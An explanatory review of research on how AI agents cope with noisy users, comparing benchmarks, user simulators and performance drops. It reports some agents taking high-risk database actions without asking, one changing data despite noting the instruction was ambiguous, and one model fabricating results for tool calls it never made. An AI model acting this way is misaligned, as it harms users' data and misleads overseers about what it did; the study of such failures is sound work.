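# How AI agents cope with noisy users: contradictory feedback, incomplete answers and abandoned clarification

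## What is a noisy user, and why does an agent depend on its user?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a booking system. Its user steers it by giving it an instruction at the start, then answering its questions and correcting its work. Clarification is the part of steering in which the agent asks about the task and the user replies. Users often write these messages in a hurry, or before they have worked out what they want. A noisy user is one whose messages are an unreliable or incomplete guide to what the user wants.

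Suppose a woman asks an agent to book her a long weekend in Lisbon, "not too expensive". The agent finds hotels from €70 to €300 a night and shortlists some from the cheaper half. An hour later, she reads the list and replies that price doesn't matter and she wants to be on the river. The agent asks whether that applies to the flights too, because the better seats cost €400 more and the airline will hold them only until midnight. She doesn't reply. Ten minutes before the deadline, the agent has to book the expensive seats, book the cheap ones or let the offer lapse, and it can't tell from her messages which she would want.

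The agent can look up prices, seats and check-in times, but apart from any hints in her past bookings, it can only learn how much she would mind paying the extra €400 from her messages. What an agent can look up and what it must ask depend on the task. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working inside an operating system or a database can list the files or inspect the tables to check whether the thing the user described exists. But when the benchmark removes the date from a question about how often Brazil scored in a match, inspecting the table no longer helps, because it may hold several matches and only the user knows which one they had in mind.

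### The user's goal as a hidden quantity

The standard formal model treats the user's wishes as hidden, so the agent has to infer them. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents, gives a full version of this model. The user has a goal *g*, say a pair of running shoes, and a set of preferences *P*, say white and under 80 dollars, and the agent sees neither directly. At each step the agent either acts in the environment, by searching or buying, or sends the user a message. A search returns a page of results, and a message returns a reply that depends on *g*, *P* and the conversation so far. The agent chooses each step based on everything it has done and seen, and the session ends when it completes the purchase or booking or runs out of steps. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, which means a series of decisions by someone who sees only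 part of the situation.

The score depends on the user's hidden preferences, regardless of what the user told the agent. Each preference scores between 0 and 1, and the outcome's score is the average, provided the outcome meets the goal. A hard preference is a requirement and scores 0 if the agent misses it. A soft preference is a wish the user would give up at some loss, so it still scores above 0 when missed. If an agent meets two hard preferences and misses a soft one that scores 0.4 when missed, the outcome scores (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8. Each message the agent sends to ask a question also uses up a step, even if the reply doesn't help.

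In this picture a reply is evidence about *P*, and noise makes the evidence weaker. As an invented example, suppose the agent thinks a tight budget and a loose one are equally likely, and people on a tight budget are four times as likely as the rest to write "not too expensive". After that message the odds of a tight budget are 4 to 1, or 80%. If users are so careless that people on a tight budget are only twice as likely to write it, the same message gets the agent to 67%. In the first case, if the user then writes that price doesn't matter, and that message is four times as likely from someone with a loose budget, the two messages cancel out and the agent is back at 50%.

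*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of conversational models, uses a coarser version without probabilities. It splits a request into slots, the pieces of information the task needs, such as a destination, a date or a budget. Each slot is unfilled, filled or in conflict. The ideal agent keeps asking until it has filled every required slot and no conflict remains, then answers. Answering when it should have asked is under-clarification, and asking when it should have answered is over-clarification.

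This scheme is easy to work with, but it can't represent a partly filled slot. An answer like "not too expensive" narrows the budget without fixing it. Taken literally, the stopping rule would also have the agent question a user who refuses to answer forever, because the slot never fills. Luo and colleagues don't apply the rule literally. They found it too costly to mark up slots for open-ended requests, so they label each turn with the right action instead. When a user declines to say more, that action is to answer the request.

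### Three kinds of noise and three look-alikes

Her first message to the agent contained an incomplete answer, which leaves out or blurs something the agent needs to know. Many different sets of preferences fit it. Her second was contradictory feedback, a message that cannot be true or satisfied together with an earlier one. No set of preferences fits both messages if they are taken at face value, so at least one must be misleading. The third problem was abandoned clarification, in which the user refuses to answer, leaves or falls silent while the agent's question is still open. The agent gets no more evidence, but the deadline still stands.

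The model in *ACCORD* has no separate way to represent silence, because the user replies to every message. One could add silence as an empty reply, but the agent would still not know why the user was silent. She might be asleep, or she might think she has already answered.

Some situations produce the same messages as noise but call for different handling. In the transcript, a change of mind looks just like a contradiction, but *P* has changed, and both messages were true when the user sent them. The agent should then drop the older one. In the invented numbers above, if the user's old budget is no evidence of her new one, an agent that knew she had changed her mind would be 80% confident of a loose budget instead of 50%.

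The wording of a reply often doesn't show whether users are contradicting themselves or have changed their minds. In Luo and colleagues' trip-planning example, the contradictory user wants to keep the trip cheap and then adds, "Actually, no need to worry about the budget, make it fancy." Plenty of people would read that as a change of mind. The benchmark generally treats replies from this type of user as needing another question, so an agent that planned the fancy trip could lose marks. Reasonable people could label this case either way, so a benchmark's single accuracy figure for contradictory users may partly reflect how it labels such cases.

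A user's answer can seem incomplete because they haven't formed a preference yet. Someone booking a flight may not mention checked luggage because it hasn't crossed their mind, and only want it once the agent shows a fare that includes it. *ACCORD* calls these triggered preferences. Its shopping example is a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has one. Direct questions don't help because the user has no preference to report yet. The agent has to show the user options and see what they react to.

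A user's request can also be clear and consistent but impossible to meet, for example because the shop is out of the colour they want. One way to tell this from a contradiction is to ask whether different stock would fix it. A riverside room in Lisbon for €60 might be available in February but not in August, whereas no room can cost both under €100 and over €200. The agent should report the problem and find out what the user would accept instead. In *ACCORD*, an outcome that meets this fallback earns full marks for that preference.

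### How researchers build a noisy user

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The main score is often the success rate, the share of tasks that end in the correct final result. Testing agents on real people is slow and hard to repeat, so benchmark builders often replace the person with a user simulator, a program, usually another language model, that plays the user.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated user in detail. The model playing the user receives a goal, instructions on how to behave and the dialogue so far, and writes messages until it produces a marker that ends the conversation. The scoring program then compares the booking database with the state it should be in. The designers add difficult behaviour to this cooperative user. For instance, they cut its message off partway, leaving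 something like "I want to res", to imitate someone who hits "send" too early. Other designers give the simulated user a persona with a fixed style, such as vague or contradictory.

Shim and colleagues also add a tracker that checks off each piece of information in the goal and makes the simulated user provide whatever is missing before it can end the conversation. If a later check finds that something was still left out, they discard the dialogue and run it again. This keeps the test fair by ensuring that the agent doesn't fail because the user withheld information.

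### Four ways to classify user noise

A benchmark tests only the kinds of noise its designers thought to include, and four groups compiled their lists in different ways.

Bao and colleagues started from theory, in particular from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers expect one another to be relevant, informative enough, truthful and clear. Their four input faults break these expectations roughly one each:

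- A flaw of intention obscures the goal, as when a user muses about technology stocks before asking how many nations won no silver medals.
- A flaw of premise rests on something false or infeasible, such as a film festival that never happened.
- A flaw of parameter leaves out a value the task needs, or clutters it with distractions.
- A flaw of expression is ambiguous or odd wording, like "moon cycle" for month.

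In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched logs of real interactions between users and agents for noise that was both frequent and harmful. They list ambiguous instructions, inconsistent instructions, redundant information, topic drift and boundary probing, in which the user tests the agent's limits. Shim and colleagues drew on marketing research about difficult customers and two collections of real chatbot conversations to identify four behaviours: asking for unavailable services, going off on tangents, losing patience and sending incomplete utterances such as "Book train, 2".

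Luo and colleagues classify users, while the others mostly classify messages. They vary five dimensions of behaviour: how much of the needed information the user covers, and how truthful, self-consistent, cooperative and specific the user is. The six resulting personas are precise, partial-vague, off-focus, contradictory, factually wrong and refusing.

| Classification | Contradiction | Incompleteness | Abandonment | What it leaves out |
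|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues: four input faults | Not in the four definitions | Yes, as parameter and expression flaws | No; the evasive persona still replies | Users who revise their intent |
| Luo and colleagues: five dimensions, six personas | Yes, as a persona | Yes, as the partial-vague persona | In part: spoken refusal, no silence | Tool use, and dialogues beyond three turns |
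| Wang and colleagues: five noise types | Yes, as inconsistent instructions | Yes, as ambiguous instructions | No | Refusal, and a category for false premises |
| Shim and colleagues: four behaviours | No | Yes, but the missing part always arrives later | No; impatient users complain and stay | Users who contradict themselves or get facts wrong |

Incompleteness is the only kind of noise that all four cover, but they mean different things by it. The traveller who writes "Book train, 2" knows what they want and will say so if asked, while a partial-vague user who wants to go "somewhere in Japan" may not yet know where they want to go.

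Wang and colleagues define inconsistent instructions as ones that conflict across several turns, and report that they are the most damaging type of user noise. Yet their published example is a single message from an airline passenger who thinks the baggage allowance is either one suitcase or three and asks the agent to confirm. The passenger is unsure rather than contradicting an earlier statement, and the answer is in the airline's records. The paper's appendix also lists contradictions in multi-turn dialogue as something future work should model. If the example is typical, the result applies more to confused questions than to users who contradict themselves across turns.

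These lists include impossible requests as a kind of noise. For example, a user may ask Shim and colleagues' agent for a window seat on a train when the booking system has no seat selection. The request is clear, but the agent cannot fulfil it. Bao and colleagues likewise class infeasible preconditions as flaws of premise. So when an agent does worse "with noisy users", part of the reason may be how it handles impossible requests.

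The categories in one scheme also don't match those in another exactly. Bao and colleagues file the benchmark of Luo and colleagues under expression and intention only, although its factually wrong user asks for a trip to Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower, which is clearly a false premise.

Bao and colleagues deliberately leave changes of mind out of their scheme. They show each simulated user the original, undamaged request and instruct it never to depart from that intent.

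None of the four includes a user who simply stops replying. The closest is the refusing persona of Luo and colleagues, who says "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." That user hands the decision to the agent, which the Lisbon traveller did not do.

The likely reason for the gap is the same concern for fairness that led Shim and colleagues to rerun their dialogues. Wang and colleagues require every altered message to leave the task solvable, and Bao and colleagues keep only tasks that at least two of three reference models could solve from the full instructions. Without rules like these, nobody could tell whether an agent failed because it was weak or because the task was impossible. But a user who walks away may leave the agent without a fact it needs to solve the task. To score that case, the designer would first have to decide what the agent should do on its own at ten to twelve,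 which the booking database does not specify.

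## How far does performance fall when users are noisy?

Researchers measure the damage from noise by running an agent on the same tasks with a clean user and with a noisy one, then comparing the success rates. The published drops range from almost nothing to about half. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, loses about a tenth of its successes in one benchmark and nearly half in another. The size of the drop seems to depend most on whether the noisy user still tells the agent everything it needs.

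### When the user still supplies everything

Two of the main comparisons build on τ-bench, a customer-service test. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes τ-bench as having 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent has to look up records, follow the company's rules and get details from a simulated customer. It succeeds if the database ends up exactly right and its replies contain all the information the task requires.

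Wang and colleagues used the successor, τ²-bench, along with VitaBench, whose tasks include deliveries and in-store services. A language model adds the noise by rewriting each user message under a prompt. The researchers revise that prompt to lower a reference agent's performance as much as possible, allowing only rewrites that leave the task solvable. They then freeze the prompt and use it on every model, so that all the agents face the same difficulty.

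Twenty-four models each attempted a quarter of the tasks four times. On τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 scores 0.81 with a clean user, 0.72 with a noisy one, and 0.61 when the noise is in the tools, for example when the booking system returns an error or half a record. Averaged over all the models, success on τ²-bench falls from 64% to 57% with user noise and to 42% with tool noise. On VitaBench the two kinds of noise have similar effects, lowering average success from 41% to 33% with user noise and to 32% with tool noise.

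The 20.8% fall that Wang and colleagues highlight combines user noise with tool noise and includes search tasks that have no user. User noise alone reduces successes by about 11% on τ²-bench and 19% on VitaBench. They say tool noise does more harm because a model can often repair a garbled request from general knowledge but can't work out what a broken database would have returned. That sounds right for τ²-bench, but it doesn't explain why user noise does nearly as much harm as tool noise on VitaBench.

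Noise that leaves tasks solvable could probably cause larger falls than these. Wang and colleagues report using o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the reference agent when tuning the prompt. Yet o3's score on τ²-bench drops only from 0.70 to 0.68 with the noisy user, one of the smallest falls of any model.

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter score, which counts a success only if every step was valid. They give each step a 1 or a 0 and multiply the step scores together with the final result. An agent that acted on a misreading for five steps and then recovered would score 0. This would exclude lucky successes, but it also penalizes recovery, which is much of what one wants from an agent with a noisy user. Their main results seem to use the ordinary success rate.

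Shim and colleagues build each of their four difficult behaviours in its own way:

- For a user who goes off on tangents, a model draws a character at random from a large collection and writes a remark to match, which the simulator merges into the ordinary message. If the agent ignores the remark, the user complains.
- The impatient user may lose their temper when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. The chance of an outburst rises each time, and after the first one the user stays cynical to the end.
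- For a user who asks for unavailable services, a model adds three requests to the goal that the system can't fulfil.
- For incomplete messages, the simulator cuts messages off or imitates terse ones from real chat logs.

They tested five models on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. Each agent had 30 steps per task. They left out eight τ-bench tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, because agents facing difficult users transferred them far too often. The table gives the average fall across the five models and both benchmarks, as a share of the success rate with the cooperative user. It also gives two models' success rates on MultiWOZ.

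| Behaviour | Average relative fall | GPT-4.1-mini (92.7% with a cooperative user) | Llama-3.1-70B (62.6% with a cooperative user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangents | 29% | 89.3% | 49.4% |
| Incomplete messages | 18% | 88.2% | 48.6% |
| Unavailable services | 12% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| Impatience | 11% | 90.7% | 47.5% |

GPT-4.1-mini appears nearly unaffected by these behaviours singly, but its score can fall much further when one user shows two of them. On τ-bench, its score falls by 0.1 points when the user's messages are incomplete, 0.4 when the user is impatient, and 7.4 when both are true. On each benchmark, five of the six possible pairs lower the score by more than the two separate falls added together. Shim and colleagues tested pairs on this model only, so it is unclear whether the same is true of weaker models. Real customers in a hurry will often be terse and irritable at once, so testing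 one behaviour at a time may underestimate how far performance falls.

The size of the fall also depends on how the researchers build the user. Shim and colleagues tried simply telling the simulator, in its prompt, to go off on tangents and send incomplete messages. GPT-4.1-mini then scored 87.6% on MultiWOZ, against 76.1% when the extra machinery produced the same two behaviours. (Which of these users is closer to a real one is a separate matter.)

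*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in the tasks and scoring of the original τ-bench, which is a caveat for all results on that benchmark. Clean and noisy runs use the same faulty tasks, so the faults don't necessarily create a false drop in performance. But they could hide a real one, because an agent that can't pass a task with any user can't score lower on it when the user is noisy.

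### Which noise does the most damage?

The detailed results of Wang and colleagues don't bear out their ranking of contradiction as the most damaging user noise. They report that ambiguity does only limited harm, yet averaging over the 16 or 17 models they list for each scenario gives these success rates:

| Scenario | Clean | Ambiguous instructions | Contradictory instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
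| Airline | 72% | 58% | 57% |
| Retail | 72% | 54% | 58% |
| In-store | 55% | 39% | 37% |
| Delivery | 38% | 35% | 39% |
| Average | 59% | 46% | 48% |

In retail, all 17 models do worse with ambiguous instructions than with contradictory ones. On in-store tasks, scores tend to be about 2 points lower with contradictory instructions. Overall, ambiguity lowers performance slightly more than contradiction does.

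Even this ranking, in which contradictions are the most harmful user behavior, rests on weak evidence because the detailed results contain oddities. In the delivery scenario, a user who drifts off topic appears to raise average success from 38% to 43%. An error in the clean score probably explains this: o3's clean delivery score is 39.0% in the user-noise results but 53.7% in the tool-noise results, although the condition should be the same. In the airline scenario, 15 of the 16 models have exactly the same score with ambiguous users as with misleading tools. Because the sample is small, scores move in steps of about 2 points and a few ties would be unsurprising, but 15 suggest that someone copied figures from one table to the other.

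The timing result may be more reliable. Wang and colleagues added noise early, midway or late in a task, and most models did worst when it came midway. They suggest that an agent is still cautious at the start and has few choices left by the end, but midway it makes firm decisions from whatever information it has and mistakes the noise for a real signal. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits what other researchers saw when they read individual failures.

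### How the agents go wrong

Shim and colleagues counted errors as well as successes, and each behaviour pushes agents into different ones.

When a user asks for something the system can't do, most of the models keep searching for a way to do it. In the MultiWOZ tests, where agents read the documentation by calling helper functions, these models fetch the same pages repeatedly. GPT-4.1-nano often hits the 30-step limit before declining the request. Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, avoids this loop but makes up results for calls it never made, and its success rate falls from 77.8% to 62.4%. The smaller Qwen3-30B also avoids the loop and loses only about one percentage point.

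Users' tangents distract agents from the task. On MultiWOZ, more runs end with nothing booked, and on τ-bench, more runs miss a required tool call. GPT-4.1-nano is affected most, and its success rate on MultiWOZ drops from 23.6% to 9.8%. It tends to ignore the user's off-topic remarks, which leads the user to complain, and the complaints use up its steps.

All five models apologise far more when users are impatient. Shim and colleagues argue that the apologies use up the limited number of steps and that the delay makes the user angrier. They note that the three models that apologise most also show progressively larger drops in performance. This is only a correlation across a few models, and the explanation fits poorly with their finding that 30 steps are enough to finish the tasks however the user behaves. Running the same dialogues with a higher step limit would show how much of the drop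 is due to apologies.

On MultiWOZ, where the agent has to look up the documentation, incomplete messages lead agents to call functions with parameter names that don't exist. This almost never happens on τ-bench, where the instructions include the documentation. Likewise, when messages are incomplete, Qwen3-30B loses nearly half its successes on MultiWOZ and none on τ-bench. So some of the drop in performance comes from agents failing to find the documentation, which a developer could fix without changing the model.

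### When the instruction itself is faulty

In the tests so far, an agent that continues the conversation long enough gets all the information it needs. Bao and colleagues instead introduced faults into the instruction itself, using the four types in their classification. They tested seven models on 200 tasks in databases and operating systems and 150 tasks that call web services. Each model worked from the original instruction, from the faulty one without being able to ask questions, and from the faulty one with permission to ask them.

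Without clarifying questions, GPT-5.2 scores 91% on the original database and operating-system tasks but 46% when the instruction leaves out a value or clutters it. Bao and colleagues measure the fall as 1 − (faulty score ÷ clean score), which gives 49% here. Averaged over models and faults, the fall is 45% for these tasks and 21% for web services, so their overall figure of about 40% is much closer to the first average than to the second. In a few cases, scores are higher with the faults than without them. Qwen3, for example, does 10% better on web services when the wording is odd.

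A large fall is to be expected here. The prompt that generates the faults calls for an instruction that an agent can solve after clarification but not without it, so an agent that is not allowed to ask should fail nearly every time. Some agents probably succeed because the fault does no harm, as when a stray remark about technology stocks is added to a question about medals. In other cases the agent may guess right. The 45% therefore depends as much on how often the faults removed something essential as it does on the agents.

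More worrying, agents often use high-risk tools without asking first. Bao and colleagues looked at database and operating-system tasks that involve such tools, and counted how often agents asked a question or refused rather than going straight ahead. Agents did so in nearly 60% of cases when the fault in the request obscured the user's goal, but in only about 29% when the fault was a false premise or a missing value.

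In one run where it could not ask for clarification, DeepSeek-V3 received an instruction to update a column with a "sensible" value wherever rows were "adequately related". It remarked that this was ambiguous but changed the data anyway, matching two rows because they had the same number of games played.

The 71% figure calls for some caution because it covers only two of the four faults, and the measure gives no credit to an agent that resolves the uncertainty by checking the database before it acts. Bao and colleagues make a milder claim in their summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, where they say that agents sometimes take risky actions instead of asking.

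*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these comparisons and tested the newest models, ten in all, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K3. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers long jobs across everyday software. Each task had 12 altered versions. Each version removed information, added irrelevant material or introduced an error in one of four places: the user's message, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. If the alteration removed something essential, the agent could ask a simulated user for it, and the user would supply it.

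Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when users were noisy. The average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, which gives partial credit, and from 25.0% to 18.4% on Toolathlon. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6-Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88 to 47.

Only a quarter of these alterations change the user's message, so the averages don't measure the effect of noisy users. For five of the models, Xu and colleagues break down the results by where the alteration was made. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other change, while on APEX-Agents faulty or cluttered procedures were the bigger problem. The instructions for writing "incorrect" user messages allow typos, odd capitals and self-corrections but require numbers, dates and names to keep their meaning, so the test doesn't include users who confidently state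 a wrong fact.

Xu and colleagues read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the original task but failed on an altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned a possible problem, and in two it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem but gave up without asking, and never suspected that its instructions or tools were at fault. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was accepting a bad value and carrying it through to the answer.

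In one example from APEX-Agents, Xu and colleagues deleted a single number from the notes carried over from the earlier conversation, and the agent got the answer wrong. A company valued at 17.1 times its earnings buys a business that earns $466 million for 4.5 times its earnings. The purchase adds (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million, to the buyer's value. The agent could have found the deleted figure, 17.1, in its slides, where it appears twice, or asked the user for it. Instead, it answered 4.5 × 466 = $2,097 million, which is just the purchase price.

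Thirty failures of one model can't show how often agents in general question their inputs. Xu and colleagues chose the model because it had the largest fall on APEX-Agents, and they didn't check how often it voiced doubts in successful runs. Only ten of the thirty failures come from APEX-Agents. Ten complete failures out of 300 runs would lower the score by about 3 points, but the model lost 41, so most of its loss there came from runs they didn't read.

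### Does it help to let the agent ask?

On the database and operating-system tasks of Bao and colleagues, letting models ask the user questions raises success by an average of about 20 points when a value is missing or cluttered, 15 when the wording is unclear, and 8 or 9 when the goal is obscure or the premise is false. Even with questions allowed, GPT-5.2 reaches only about 65% when a value is missing, compared with 91% on the original tasks. Success also depends on the type of user. Averaged over the seven models, it is 57% with an avoidant user, who hesitates to give details, and 67% to 70% with a rational or a spontaneous one.

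On the web-service tasks, giving agents the option to ask questions seems to lower performance. When the wording is unclear, average success is 25 points lower with the option than without it. Bao and colleagues call this a "Clarification Paradox" and describe the drops as universal. They attribute the drops to the fact that an agent can't inspect a web service as it can a database. They say the extra dialogue, on top of long documentation, overloads the agent's context, the text it has to keep track of while it works.

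The results for individual models look quite different from the average:

| Model | Unclear wording, no questions | Unclear wording, questions allowed | Average change over all four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 51% | +1 point |
| GLM-4.7 | 73% | 71% | +1 point |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 35% | −2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72% | 71% | −4 points |
| Qwen3 | 75% | 32% | −35 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64% | 5% | −48 points |
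| Llama 4 | 68% | 6% | −54 points |

Three models' scores collapse, while the other four lose about 1 point on average. Opaque services don't seem to make clarification harmful in general, because GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 don't show the same drop.

The length of the dialogues also counts against overload. On web services, successful runs average 3.1 to 3.5 rounds when the agent may ask, against 3.4 with the original instruction. Failed runs get shorter, and those of Llama 4 average about one round or less, so it fails before any dialogue has built up. On databases and operating systems, successful runs lengthen from 4.8 rounds to between 5.4 and 5.9, but the option to ask helps there, which is the reverse of what overload would cause. This doesn't rule out overload altogether, because a round can hold more or less text.

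The failures that Bao and colleagues examined closely suggest a more ordinary cause. One model had formatted its calls correctly, but once it had the option to ask questions, it began to leave out quotation marks and mismatch brackets, and the service rejected the calls. Another stopped after an empty search result without asking a question, although it had worked around the same result when it had no option to ask. Bao and colleagues mention both problems as further causes, but these seem more likely to be the main cause, since a few models that can't handle the extra action in their instructions would produce this split. Counting the malformed calls for each model would settle the question. For now, the web-service result is a reason to test a particular model before adding a clarification option, but it doesn't show that asking is harmful wherever the agent can't see inside the system.

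### Why the percentages don't line up

| Study | What the noise affects | Can the agent ask? | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The user's messages; the task stays solvable | Yes | 11% on τ²-bench, 19% on VitaBench |
| Shim and colleagues | The user's messages; everything arrives in the end | Yes | 11% to 29%, depending on the behaviour |
| Bao and colleagues | The instruction; the faults should make a question necessary | No | 45% on databases and operating systems, 21% on web services |
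| Xu and colleagues | The user's message, procedures, earlier conversation or tool descriptions | Yes, if something is missing | 22% on APEX-Agents, 26% on Toolathlon |

All four find that average performance falls when users are noisy, and that a model's score without noise is a poor guide to how much it will lose. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but with noisy users Hunyuan-3-High loses 16% of that score and Qwen3.8-Max loses 43%.

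Studies disagree on whether better models lose less performance when users are noisy. Wang and colleagues find that models in reasoning mode are, if anything, slightly less robust in most scenarios. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the three most capable models lose less than half as much performance as the rest, but with only ten models the trend isn't statistically significant. Shim and colleagues find an advantage for the larger GPT model but not for the larger Qwen model.

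Relative falls depend heavily on the starting score. On τ-bench, tangents lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 6 points and GPT-4.1-nano's by 5. The relative falls were 13% and 43%, and the second is much larger because GPT-4.1-nano solved only 12% of the tasks with a cooperative user. The Toolathlon figures have the same weakness. Hunyuan-3-High solved 4 of the 25 original tasks, so solving one more or one fewer would have noticeably changed its 48% fall.

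GPT-5.2 allows the clearest comparison between studies because two of them tested it. It loses 11% of its successes when the user is noisy on τ²-bench, and an average of 44% when the instructions are faulty on database and operating system tasks. The τ²-bench test lets the model ask questions and keeps the task solvable, while the other test forbids questions and uses instructions meant to require them. When Bao and colleagues let the model ask questions in the second test, the loss shrinks to about 30%. The remaining gap could come from the tasks, the strength of the noise or the way the simulated users answer, and no experiment has separated these.

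Success rates also leave out some of the cost of running an agent. Xu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on average when inputs were faulty. A small number of very long runs account for the increase, while the typical run used about as many tokens as before. The benchmark counts those long runs as successes, but someone paying for the agent would notice them.

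None of these averages weights each kind of noise by how often real users produce it. If, for example, one customer in fifty goes off on tangents and one in three leaves out a date, performance in everyday use could fall by much more or much less than any figure in the table.

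## Do simulated noisy users behave like real ones?

Nearly all the published drops in performance come from tests in which a language model plays the user. In comparisons with people, these simulated users tend to give more information at once and hardly ever leave the conversation. They may object too little or too much, depending on the model and the setting. These differences can make an agent's measured success rate too high or too low.

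### What a test requires of its user

In τ-bench, the simulated customer has a fixed goal and ends the conversation after achieving it. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, points out that this customer cannot give up that goal. A real passenger might hear the change fee and decide to keep the old flight, but a simulated one does so only if its instructions include that choice.

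The difficult users that Shim and colleagues built can't abandon clarification either, however impatient they sound. The tracker makes them supply every detail before they leave, and the researchers rerun a dialogue if something is missing. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, at most about 10% of first attempts left something out. A second model stops the user from ending the conversation while the agent still has something to do or is waiting for a confirmation.

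The most detailed rules come from a test of voice agents in airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Bench*, give each simulated caller a goal and a decision tree, which might have the caller accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra. After the call, a language model looks for five faults in the caller:

- withholding information the agent needs
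- hanging up too early, for example in the same turn as giving the agent something to act on
- departing from the decision tree
- asking for changes outside the goal
- repeating a request the agent has already fulfilled

If it finds any of these faults, the software runs the call again before scoring the agent. The caller may give up only in set circumstances, such as when the agent has made no progress for five consecutive turns. Across four voice agents, 12% of trials needed a rerun, nearly always because of the caller's behaviour. Of the 714 trials that this check flagged, 64% involved hanging up early and 29% involved missing information. Many had more than one fault.

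Like the reruns of Shim and colleagues, these rules keep the test fair, because Bogavelli and colleagues work out the correct final state of the database by assuming that the caller follows the decision tree. Many of the early exits are probably simulator errors rather than realistic impatience. But it would be normal for a real caller to say "Yes, the 7:40 is fine, bye" and hang up, and this test would discard that call even though a good agent would go on to make the booking.

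Such tests measure an agent's success rate only among users who finish the conversation. Suppose an agent succeeds with 80% of those users, and a quarter of its real users leave early. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 60%, if it fails everyone who leaves, to 85%, if it succeeds with all of them.

Checks on the simulator also prevent the opposite error, because a simulated user that breaks its rules can make a task too easy. In *ARGUS* (2026), 48% to 61% of successes with ordinary simulators came from dialogues in which the simulator had broken a rule, for example by revealing key information too soon or accepting any compromise when the agent struggled. With the paper's own simulator, the share was 34%. Some of these agents might have succeeded anyway, so the share of false successes could be lower.

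### The same tasks with people

The largest comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people in the United States, recruited online. They played the customer in all 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same roles. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most simulators gave it a higher score than people did.

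This may be because people wrote shorter messages. In the transcripts, 29% of their messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. One person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked for them, later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o did the same task in three turns of full sentences.

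The researchers combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they double the smaller of the two rates and divide by the sum of both. People were polite in 15.3% of messages and GPT-4o in 49%, so the score for politeness is 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49), or about 48 out of 100. The full index also covers the agent's success rates and the ratings users gave it. The best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another.

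Prompting a simulator to be noisier did not make it match real users. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as people are, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, about twice the human rate. Signs of emotion fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, although the prompt asked for frustration. The match with human success rates also got worse. The test was small and covered only one prompt, but none of these studies comes closer to comparing a deliberately noisy simulator with people on the same tasks.

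When an agent scores poorly with a model trained to imitate users, the model may be realistic or it may just be confused. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that assistants performed substantially worse with a simulator trained on real users' messages, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. All four specialised simulators in the τ-bench comparison also lowered the agent's success rate, to below its level with human users, but the researchers blame poor role-play. One simulator sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

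*Lost in Simulation* found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be either lower or higher than with real people. The study used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, set by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. It recruited about 40 people in each of nine groups, defined by country and, in the United States, by age and dialect (one group had only 22). The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45% with US participants, but the gaps were larger at some difficulty levels. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded 31% of the time with people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, the rate fell to 39%.

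Part of this mismatch is probably due to chance. A task that fails all five runs through bad luck will tend to do better next time, whoever the user is. With no other information about a task, a reasonable estimate of its true success rate is about 14% (1 in 7) after five failures in five runs, and 57% (4 in 7) after three successes in five. The results with people are still far from those figures, but they are rough because there were only three tasks per level.

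The agent's results also depend on which model plays the user. With the agent fixed, changing that model moved the success rate on all 115 retail tasks from 67% to 76%. That difference is about as large as the average effect of user noise that Wang and colleagues measured on τ²-bench. A simulator also matches some groups of people better than others. The agent succeeded on 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's results were further from those of the African American Vernacular English speakers.

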